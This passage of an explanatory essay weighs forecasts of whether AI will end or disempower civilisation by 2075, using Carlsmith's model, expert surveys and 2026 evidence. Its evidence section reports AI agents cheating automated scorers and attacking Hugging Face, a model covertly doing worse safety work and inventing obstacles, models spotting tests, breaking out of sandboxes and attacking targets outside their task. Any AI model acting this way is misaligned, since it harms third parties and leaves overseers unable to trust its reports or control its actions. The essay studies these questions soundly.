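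Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave overall estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and half of them gave 2% or less. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, mostly because he put the chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones at 0.1% and the chance of disempowerment at 0.5%. Soares gave the highest. Smaller disagreements also produced very different totals. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for three premises and between two-fifths and just over half of Carlsmith's figures for the other three, which lowered the total from Carlsmith's 5% to 0.5%.

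The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's figure. But they expected much less harm from unsafe systems than he did, and gave disempowerment only a 5% chance even after a trillion dollars of damage. Asked for an overall probability, they gave 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Part of that gap could be statistical, because the median forecaster on one premise need not be the median forecaster on another. Carlsmith read their arguments and moved only slightly towards their view.

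He also regards the last premise as largely an ethical question, so a forecast of survival to 2075 can leave it out. On the strict reading, disempowerment already counts as failure, and the relevant figures are about 5.4% and 0.5%. If survival requires only a living, functioning civilisation, both figures overstate the risk from this kind of disaster, because disempowered humans might still have one.

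### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead start with four ways humanity could avoid destruction by AI, all of which would have to fail for humanity to be destroyed. Scientific barriers might prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). If extremely powerful systems do arrive, their goals might keep them from destroying us (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight).

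Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance of destruction implied by the estimates of several imaginary forecasters. The probability that each way of avoiding destruction succeeds assumes that the earlier ways have failed.

| Way to survive | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Believer in alignment | Believer in a ban | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
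| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of destruction | 0.01% | 6% | 22% | 48% | 66% |

The strong optimist considers each way to survive nine times as likely as the pessimist does, and the pessimist's estimate of the risk of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is too confident. If AI has at least a 20% chance of becoming extremely powerful, keeping the risk of destruction below 5% requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will work. This calculation is a useful check on the view that powerful AI is likely but the danger is negligible.

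The figures, however, cover a few thousand years, not just the period to 2075. They include extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not the mere loss of political control. The barriers would have to hold for only 49 years to reach 2075. If oversight had a 50% chance of failing over 2,000 years, and the risk were the same every year, it would have only a 1.7% chance of failing by 2075. But much of the danger could come during the transition, which could put that chance much closer to 50%.

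This model has the same logical structure as Carlsmith's, in which disaster requires all six premises to be true and we survive if any one is false. Starting from survival mainly shifts the burden of argument to optimists, who have to say what will save us. The number of steps also affects the estimate. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave every step 50% would get a 6% risk from the four ways to survive and a 1.6% risk from Carlsmith's six premises. Cappelen and colleagues allow for other survival stories, and adding a fifth at 50% would halve the 6% risk to 3%.

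### How the arrival date enters the forecast

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026), published on Astral Codex Ten in June, avoids a long chain by starting from a "point of no return". This is the point after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass it will want to do so. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, or a war or engineered disease on the way to superintelligence. The total is

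$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.44$$

Alexander puts the risk at 20% if doom means an AI whose goal is to eliminate humanity, and 44% if it means existential catastrophe. The risk of civilisation not surviving to 2075 would lie between the two, because existential catastrophe includes wars that could end civilisation but also comfortable dictatorships that would not. His 20% depends on the present level of safety work, and he would give 50% if companies did only as much as ordinary commercial incentives encouraged.

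These probabilities apply only once AI passes the point of no return, so a forecast for 2075 must also include the probability that it does so by then. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives a 25% chance that the point of no return will follow AGI within three years, 50% within ten and 75% within fifty.

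Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey, expect AGI later (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, used a stricter definition. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

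The next table combines each set of AGI dates with Alexander's gaps and risks. It is a rough calculation that treats the date and the gap as independent and fills in the years between the published figures.

| AGI dates from | AI passes the point of no return by the end of 2075 | It wants humanity gone | Any existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 60% | 12% | 26% |
| LEAP experts | 40% | 8% | 18% |

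Moving the median date from 2034 to 2050 lowers the estimated risk by only about a third, because both dates leave time for the point of no return to come before 2075. The estimate depends most on how much probability a forecaster puts on the point of no return coming after 2075 or never. A forecaster who used Alexander's dates but thought it would always come within ten years of AGI would get a much higher figure than 60%.

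Forecasts of arrival can change a lot within a year. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project predicted superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that unless companies deliberately slowed down, 2027 would probably bring AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. This was a response to an estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of such AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

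These dates refer to different milestones, so comparing them gives only a rough size for the swings. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that experts, and especially superforecasters, had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress, which is some reason to expect AGI earlier than the LEAP experts do. Moving AGI from 2034 to 2028 barely changes the chance that the transition happens by 2075. It could affect the chance of surviving the transition much more, because people would have six fewer years to solve alignment or agree on rules.

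### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. When people estimate a later step, they may fail to imagine that the earlier ones have happened, and they may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. If six steps each had a 95% chance, the chance of all six would be 74%. A cautious forecaster who gave each step 80% would get 26%, or 11% if there were ten steps.

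In response to the objection, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises. He gave 65% to the systems being feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build and 20% to catastrophe following. Multiplied together, these again came to about 5%. The agreement is only weak reassurance, since he was already used to his original numbers. He also stated the premises in positive form, estimating the probability at each step that things would go well.

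A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an early version of Carlsmith's report, objected that a 5% risk meant being about 95% confident that no such disaster would happen, which seemed far too confident. Carlsmith replied that failing to split a claim into steps can hide how many things have to be true for the claim to hold. He is right that this error is just as possible. For example, a vivid story about an AI takeover can seem 30% likely until someone lists what it requires.

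One way to check for the fallacy is to ask the same people for both kinds of estimate. Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* describes a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. Their average direct estimate of catastrophe, given that AGI exists, was 23%, while multiplying their average answers for each step gave 19%. Among the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39% and 30%. Some respondents may have adjusted their answers to be consistent, but the gap is small compared with the differences between people. The gap can be larger for an individual. Kokotajlo's answers to Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 44%, yet his overall estimate was 65%.

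### Many routes to disaster

A chain also covers only one route. AI could cause a catastrophe without all of Carlsmith's premises being true, for example if a small group used obedient systems to seize power, so Carlsmith describes his estimate as a lower bound. If there were four independent routes, each with a 5% chance of leading to disaster, the overall risk would be

$$1 - 0.95^4 = 0.185$$

or almost 19%. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, gave 30% to Carlsmith's scenario and 35 to 40% to an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way.

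Some critics go further and say that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thinks that asking how humanity avoids catastrophe, instead of how it reaches a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, biases estimates of the risk downwards. Soares made a similar objection. Suppose that reaching safety requires developers to solve alignment, companies to use the solution, governments to prevent misuse and rival powers to avoid war. If each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, humanity has a 6% chance of reaching safety and a 94% chance of failing. If disaster required four such steps instead, its probability would be only 6%.

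Which picture is right depends on whether one success can make up for several failures, not on how the steps are listed. One success might be enough if a working method of alignment would spread quickly to every developer and aligned systems would help contain the others. If every developer had to succeed separately, and one failure could be fatal, survival would need a long run of successes. A forecast for 2075 also doesn't need to require lasting safety, because civilisation could reach 2075 while still in danger.

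A forecaster can estimate the risk from a list of requirements for disaster and again from a list of requirements for survival. If the first gives a 5% risk and the second gives an 80% risk, at least one of the lists must be wrong. Looking for the step that accounts for the difference is more useful than averaging the two results.

### Linked steps and the 1.6% estimate

The steps in these models often have common causes. Fierce competition between companies would make them more likely to release unsafe systems, more likely to ignore warnings and less able to stop once things went wrong. Recursive self-improvement could bring AGI early and also shorten the gap between AGI and the point of no return. If a forecaster knows how strong such a cause is, conditional probabilities can account for the dependence between steps. Usually the forecaster is unsure, and that uncertainty affects several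 steps at once.

Bates's estimate starts from the survey of 42 people and a version of Carlsmith's model that assumes AGI exists. Bates made 5,000 artificial forecasts, each by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the answers. About half of the results were below 3%, while about one in twenty were 50% or more. The headline figure of 1.6% is the *geometric mean* of the results, found by multiplying all 5,000 together and taking the 5,000th root.

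Most results were low because one low answer is enough to make the product low. If one step is only 10% likely, the disaster can be at most 10% likely, however likely the other steps are. For example, suppose a disaster has three steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, independently of the others.

| Steps with a probability of 90% | Share of cases | Chance of disaster |
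|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| Three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |

Half of the cases have a risk below 1%. The ordinary mean is 12.5%, and the geometric mean is 2.7%. A forecaster who doesn't know which case is real should report 12.5%, because if 8,000 worlds were divided among the cases in these proportions, disaster would strike about 1,000 of them. Someone who used the geometric mean to set a price of $2.70 for a ticket that pays $100 if disaster strikes, and sold one for each world, would take in $21,600 and pay out about $100,000.

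Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. They pointed out that the average number of civilisations can be high even if there is a good chance that there are none. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy held ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but seeing none would not be surprising. The average is misleading there because the question is whether any exist, and the chance of that is 50%. In the AI model, each result is already a probability. If a coin toss decided whether disaster was certain or impossible, the risk would again be 50%, but the geometric mean of 100% and 0% would be zero.

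The ordinary mean of Bates's simulated forecasts should be close to 19%, because the mean of the products equals the product of the means when the answers are drawn independently. So the survey supports a figure of about 19% for these respondents, conditional on AGI, and 1.6% is not a corrected estimate of the same probability. Combining the views of people who disagree is a separate problem, and some methods for it use geometric means.

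Correlation between the steps can raise the mean further. Suppose the three steps in the example either all have a probability of 10% or all have 90%. The risk is then 0.1% in half of the cases and 72.9% in the other half. The mean is 36.5%, almost three times as high as when the probabilities vary independently, while the geometric mean is still 2.7%. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Picking each answer from a different respondent separates the answers of people who think that every step is dangerous for the same reason.

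Carlsmith got the low end of his range, 1%, by putting low values on all the premises, and the high end, 40%, by putting high values on all of them. The values would move together like this if the steps were strongly linked. If he gave a quarter of his confidence to 1%, half to 5% and a quarter to 40% (weights invented for illustration), he should report almost 13%.

So a forecast should report the ordinary mean, accounting for the links between steps. It should also give the spread, because research can be very valuable when a 12.5% average combines tiny and enormous risks, rather than reflecting a 12.5% risk in every case. If researchers found that one of the three independent steps had a probability of 10%, the forecast would fall from 12.5% to 2.5%, and if they found 90%, it would rise to 22.5%. In Bates's results, the most useful difference between the safe and dangerous cases was whether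 a misbehaving AI could gain enough power to disempower humanity, so that step is a better subject for further research than one on which nearly everyone already agrees.

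## What experiments and incidents with today's AI systems show

Nobody can yet test whether an AI could disempower humanity, but researchers can observe how often AI systems misbehave and how well developers correct them. Each observation should move a forecast according to its likelihood ratio. Someone who puts the risk of disaster at 10% has odds of 1 to 9. If they then see something twice as likely in a world heading for disaster as in a safe one, the odds become 2 to 9:

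$$\frac{2}{2+9} = 0.18$$

So 10% becomes 18%. Evidence half as likely in the dangerous world would lower it to 5%.

How much an incident should change a forecast depends on how likely the forecaster thought it was in a dangerous world and in a safe one. Suppose she put the chance that the world is dangerous at 10%, and thought a serious incident by now was 90% likely in a dangerous world and 60% likely in a safe one. An incident then raises her estimate to 14%, and no incident would have lowered it to just under 3%. Someone who raises their estimate after every incident, and also raises it when nothing happens because the systems must be hiding something, has made a mistake.

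Most of this evidence also bears on only one part of the forecast. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones. Evidence that is twice as likely if this is true as if it is false would raise the 40% to 57%. His overall estimate would rise only from 5.1% to 7.3% if his other five probabilities stayed the same.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI *agents*, systems that work through long tasks by themselves. It ran them in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be isolated. One agent concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up an unsanctioned message board. Within a week about 1,200 agents were using the board to help one another cheat, and about 700 had joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

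OpenAI let two outside groups study about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. The groups were METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents put a lot of effort into making their cheating look legitimate to the scorer, but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

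Cheating is so common that by itself it is little evidence of which world we are in. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). More capable models didn't cheat more often, and AISI thinks the rate depends mainly on how developers train a model. This is mildly encouraging because developers can change the training.

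The scale and persistence of the July attack are more informative. Hundreds of agents organised themselves around an aim that nobody had given them, attacked a real company to pursue it, and stuck to their plans for days. This also counts against a hopeful prediction by researchers at Anthropic, who had found that models' errors become more scattered as tasks get harder. They expected future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursued a wrong goal. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects that their method measures only how consistent a model's answers are on tasks with known solutions. However, the July agents were only trying to pass a test, which is a much narrower goal than gaining power over people.

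Other incidents followed the same pattern. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of the institute's own tests took sustained action against real people, which led it to pause its riskiest evaluations. These incidents aren't independent evidence, because developers train most leading models in similar ways, with rewards for finishing the task. Three independent incidents with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of 3.4, but here the second and third should move a forecast much less than the first.

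### Worse work on safety research

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model was covertly doing worse work on some safety research. Staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. To check, OpenAI gave Astra pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

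*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an account by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation for the gap and found no sign that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. The gap was still five percentage points when OpenAI removed the open refusals, but fell to 0.75 points when it removed every case in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. The gap had grown from nearly zero to six points during *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well.

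People who accept these facts still disagree about what they mean. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* collects some reactions. Soares called the underperformance the kind of surprise that signals developers have no idea what is going on inside their models. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon thought the model was merely uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to break rules. The researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help.

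If roon is right about the motive, the finding is poor evidence that AI systems will turn against people. It is better evidence that alignment is hard, because OpenAI's training produced behaviour that OpenAI didn't want, and its monitors for misbehaviour mostly missed it. The finding also matters because many plans for making superintelligence safe rely on AI to do much of the research, and those plans could fail if the AI quietly did that work badly, whatever its reasons.

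### Models that suspect a test

A model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised that it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), which covers the same research, reports that models also sometimes perform differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

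A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned. A well-aligned model passes a certain test 95% of the time, and a badly misaligned one passes 50% of the time. If the model passes, the chance it is misaligned falls from 10% to 5.5%. Now suppose a misaligned model would recognise the test 96% of the time and then behave as well as an aligned one. A pass would then lower the chance only from 10% to 9.8%, so the developers would learn almost nothing from it.

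Real models probably fall between these cases, since a model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that this would weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). Developers can also read a model's written reasoning, but this check is getting less reliable too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

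### Signs that alignment is improving

Some alignment training has improved models' behaviour in situations unlike those they were trained on. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas in which the AI itself had to choose. It also helped to train models on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases that resembled the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. These results support the hope that a model can learn something general about good behaviour, at least if developers teach it reasons as well as examples.

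However, the successes may be exceptions. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Superintelligence would face situations that no developer had trained it for, so how well alignment training generalises is one of the most important uncertainties in the forecast.

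Newer models also take fewer improper actions in many tests. In a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Claude Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks at OpenAI, Astra likewise drew about half as many warnings of serious misalignment as Sol.

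But a model can improve on one test and get worse on another. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports both the simulation at OpenAI and a test by AISI of whether models would attack simulated targets outside their assigned task. Astra carried out a full attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. Astra carried out far fewer full attacks when the instructions stated the limits more explicitly, which suggests that part of the problem is easy to fix. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's warning that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that it scored better on tests that somebody built.

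A lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't always mean less danger. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often but people give it a hundred times as much work, the number of failures rises tenfold. Each failure may also be worse, because people trust a better model with more important tasks and watch it less closely. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, cites Anthropic's view that the same model can be its best aligned so far and the one whose alignment failures are most dangerous.

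OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that staff saw while using a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, designed tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This is how optimists expect alignment to improve, and it works as long as each failure is small enough to recover from.

### Why the same evidence moves people differently

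The table gives likelihood ratios that two imaginary people might assign to this evidence if both started with a risk estimate of 10%. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

| Evidence | Worried reader | Relaxed reader |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents | 2 | 1.2 |
| Covertly worse work on safety research | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Alignment training that carried over | 0.9 | 0.7 |
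| Fewer improper actions in newer models | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| All four multiplied | 2.4 | 0.65 |
| Risk of disaster afterwards | 21% | 7% |

The relaxed reader thinks incidents like these would also happen in a safe world, because engineers learn from early failures. The worried reader thinks developers on course to align superintelligence would by now be able to predict how their models behave. She also gives little weight to the good test results, because the models may have recognised that they were being tested.

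They end up a factor of three apart, whereas the starting points people take from history can differ by a factor of a hundred. The evidence from current models therefore can't explain why some people put the risk near zero and others near certainty. Moving from 10% to 90% would take a combined likelihood ratio of 81, and nothing researchers observed in 2026 comes close.

### Good alignment or limited capability

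A forecaster needs to know why the present risk from AI is low. A model may pose little danger because it wouldn't try to do serious harm, or because it couldn't do much harm if it tried. If a model has a 10% chance of being badly misaligned, and a misaligned one has a 1% chance of managing to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 0.1%. A more capable model with the same chance of being misaligned but a 50% chance of succeeding would pose a 5% risk. If the first model instead had only a 0.1% chance of being badly misaligned, and later models were equally well aligned, the risk would stay at or below 0.1% however capable they became.

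In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low, up from very low in February, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it.

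METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion earlier in the year, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found the company's evidence inadequate, but agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because other evidence indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields.

Anthropic's own case has a similar weakness. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, but that if it did exist, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

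AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, mostly because today's systems are not capable enough to cause one. The lack of a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that alignment methods work, and companies are spending enormous sums to make these systems more capable.

### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

How long that limit will last depends partly on how much AI speeds up its own development. The most detailed outside study of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up, and it saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next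 year. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

The number warrants caution because it covers only well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani) sets out this and other caveats. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

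Data from other companies are mixed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

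Full automation could still arrive quickly. Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. Inc. Russia reports these figures from a letter AISI's leaders sent to the British prime minister. The leaders also list factors that could slow automation, including shortages of computing power and new training data, and AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results.

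A faster pace leaves society less time to adapt, and laws, inspections and treaties would not speed up to match. Changes that would have taken ten years at the old pace would take five at twice that pace, and a little over two if the pace then kept doubling every year.

Safety research would also have to keep up. AI helps most with tasks that a computer can grade, but much safety research is hard to check, and AISI warns that cheating is especially dangerous in such work. If capabilities research becomes twice as fast and safety research only 1.5 times as fast, developers will reach each new level of capability with 25% less safety research done than if neither had sped up. Astra's poor work on safety tasks makes such a gap more plausible. A forecaster who accepts METR's estimate should therefore somewhat lower their estimate of the chance that civilisation survives the transition.

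### Weaker systems as a sample of stronger ones

All this evidence comes from systems that people can still mostly oversee and correct, but the forecast is about systems that may be far more capable than their overseers. This is the difficulty behind MIRI's "first critical try". A researcher told Axios that models smarter than people could fool them, and that many of today's protections would then be useless (reported in HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem*).

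Results from one model are already an unreliable guide to the next, even when the two are released within months of each other. Tests of Sol would not have predicted Astra's poor work on safety research, and Mythos 5's 39% would have been a poor forecast for Mythos 5.2. The gap between any of these models and superintelligence is much larger, and it includes the point at which a system could first resist correction.

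A forecaster can allow for this by moving the likelihood ratios closer to 1. Suppose there is an even chance that we can learn nothing about superintelligence from how current models behave. A ratio of 2 then falls to 1.5, which raises a 10% risk to 14% instead of 18%. The same correction changes the worried reader's 21% to 16% and the relaxed reader's 7% to 8%. The worried reader has the better case so far, because the failures happened whether or not anyone was looking for them, while much of the reassurance comes from tests that the models may have recognised as tests. Someone who began 2026 at 10% could reasonably end it a few percentage points higher.

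## Surveys of experts and forecasting tournaments

Many people base their estimates on those of experts, who have published them for more than twenty years. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to 2100. If the yearly risk were constant, even odds would mean about a 30% chance of failure in any 49-year period, such as 2026 to 2075. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimates were 19% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 5% for extinction caused by superintelligent AI. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He gave AI one in ten, engineered pandemics one in thirty and nuclear war one in a thousand.

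Rees and Ord each gave their own judgement, and the people at the conference had come because they were worried about the subject. Later studies asked more people, and some paid them to think harder.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. In the main question about extinction, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

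The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. A forecaster who thought each respondent equally likely to have the right view should use the mean, for the same reason that the ordinary mean was right for Bates's simulated forecasts. But a few people who misread the question or answered carelessly can move the mean by several points, so the median is the safer description of what a typical AI researcher thinks.

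Random subsets of respondents got different versions of the question. The median was 10% for the version about humans being unable to control advanced AI, even though this is only one way AI could cause extinction. The median was 5% for the version about the next hundred years, the same as for the version with no time limit. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction.

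About 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from AI that outperforms humans at every task were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. A researcher can therefore be hopeful about AI and still think it is far more dangerous than the technologies regulators normally approve.

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, which leaves a lot of room for error. Of the respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If only 30% of nonrespondents would have done the same, the share among everyone contacted would be 34%, and the median for the whole group would be below 5%. When Grace (2024) announced the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's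 main American association, opened it but declined to answer because many of the questions took what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this bias is large. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, most participants were paid, and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Women were less likely to respond and gave less extreme answers in both directions. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of the danger, so a more representative sample might have been more worried.

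Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good reason to think that worried activists did not produce the result by flooding the survey, but it gives little reason to trust the 5% as an estimate of the danger. Someone who has hardly thought about a question may choose 5% just to mean "unlikely".

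Other surveys of researchers give a different impression. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers suggests they are not concerned about this threat. Grace points out that only 4% of the people contacted responded, and that the survey left out a fifth of the completed answers. Both findings can also be true, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still be more concerned about fraud or mass surveillance, which are already happening.

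A newer, much smaller survey by the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible. Nearly half expected AI's long-term effect to be good. Sandle (2026) writes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in what appears to be the same survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. Even a perfectly random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about nine points on the 30% figure. The result shows that worry is common in the field, but because "plausible" is not a probability, it doesn't measure how likely civilisation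 is to survive to 2075.

### The MIT panel

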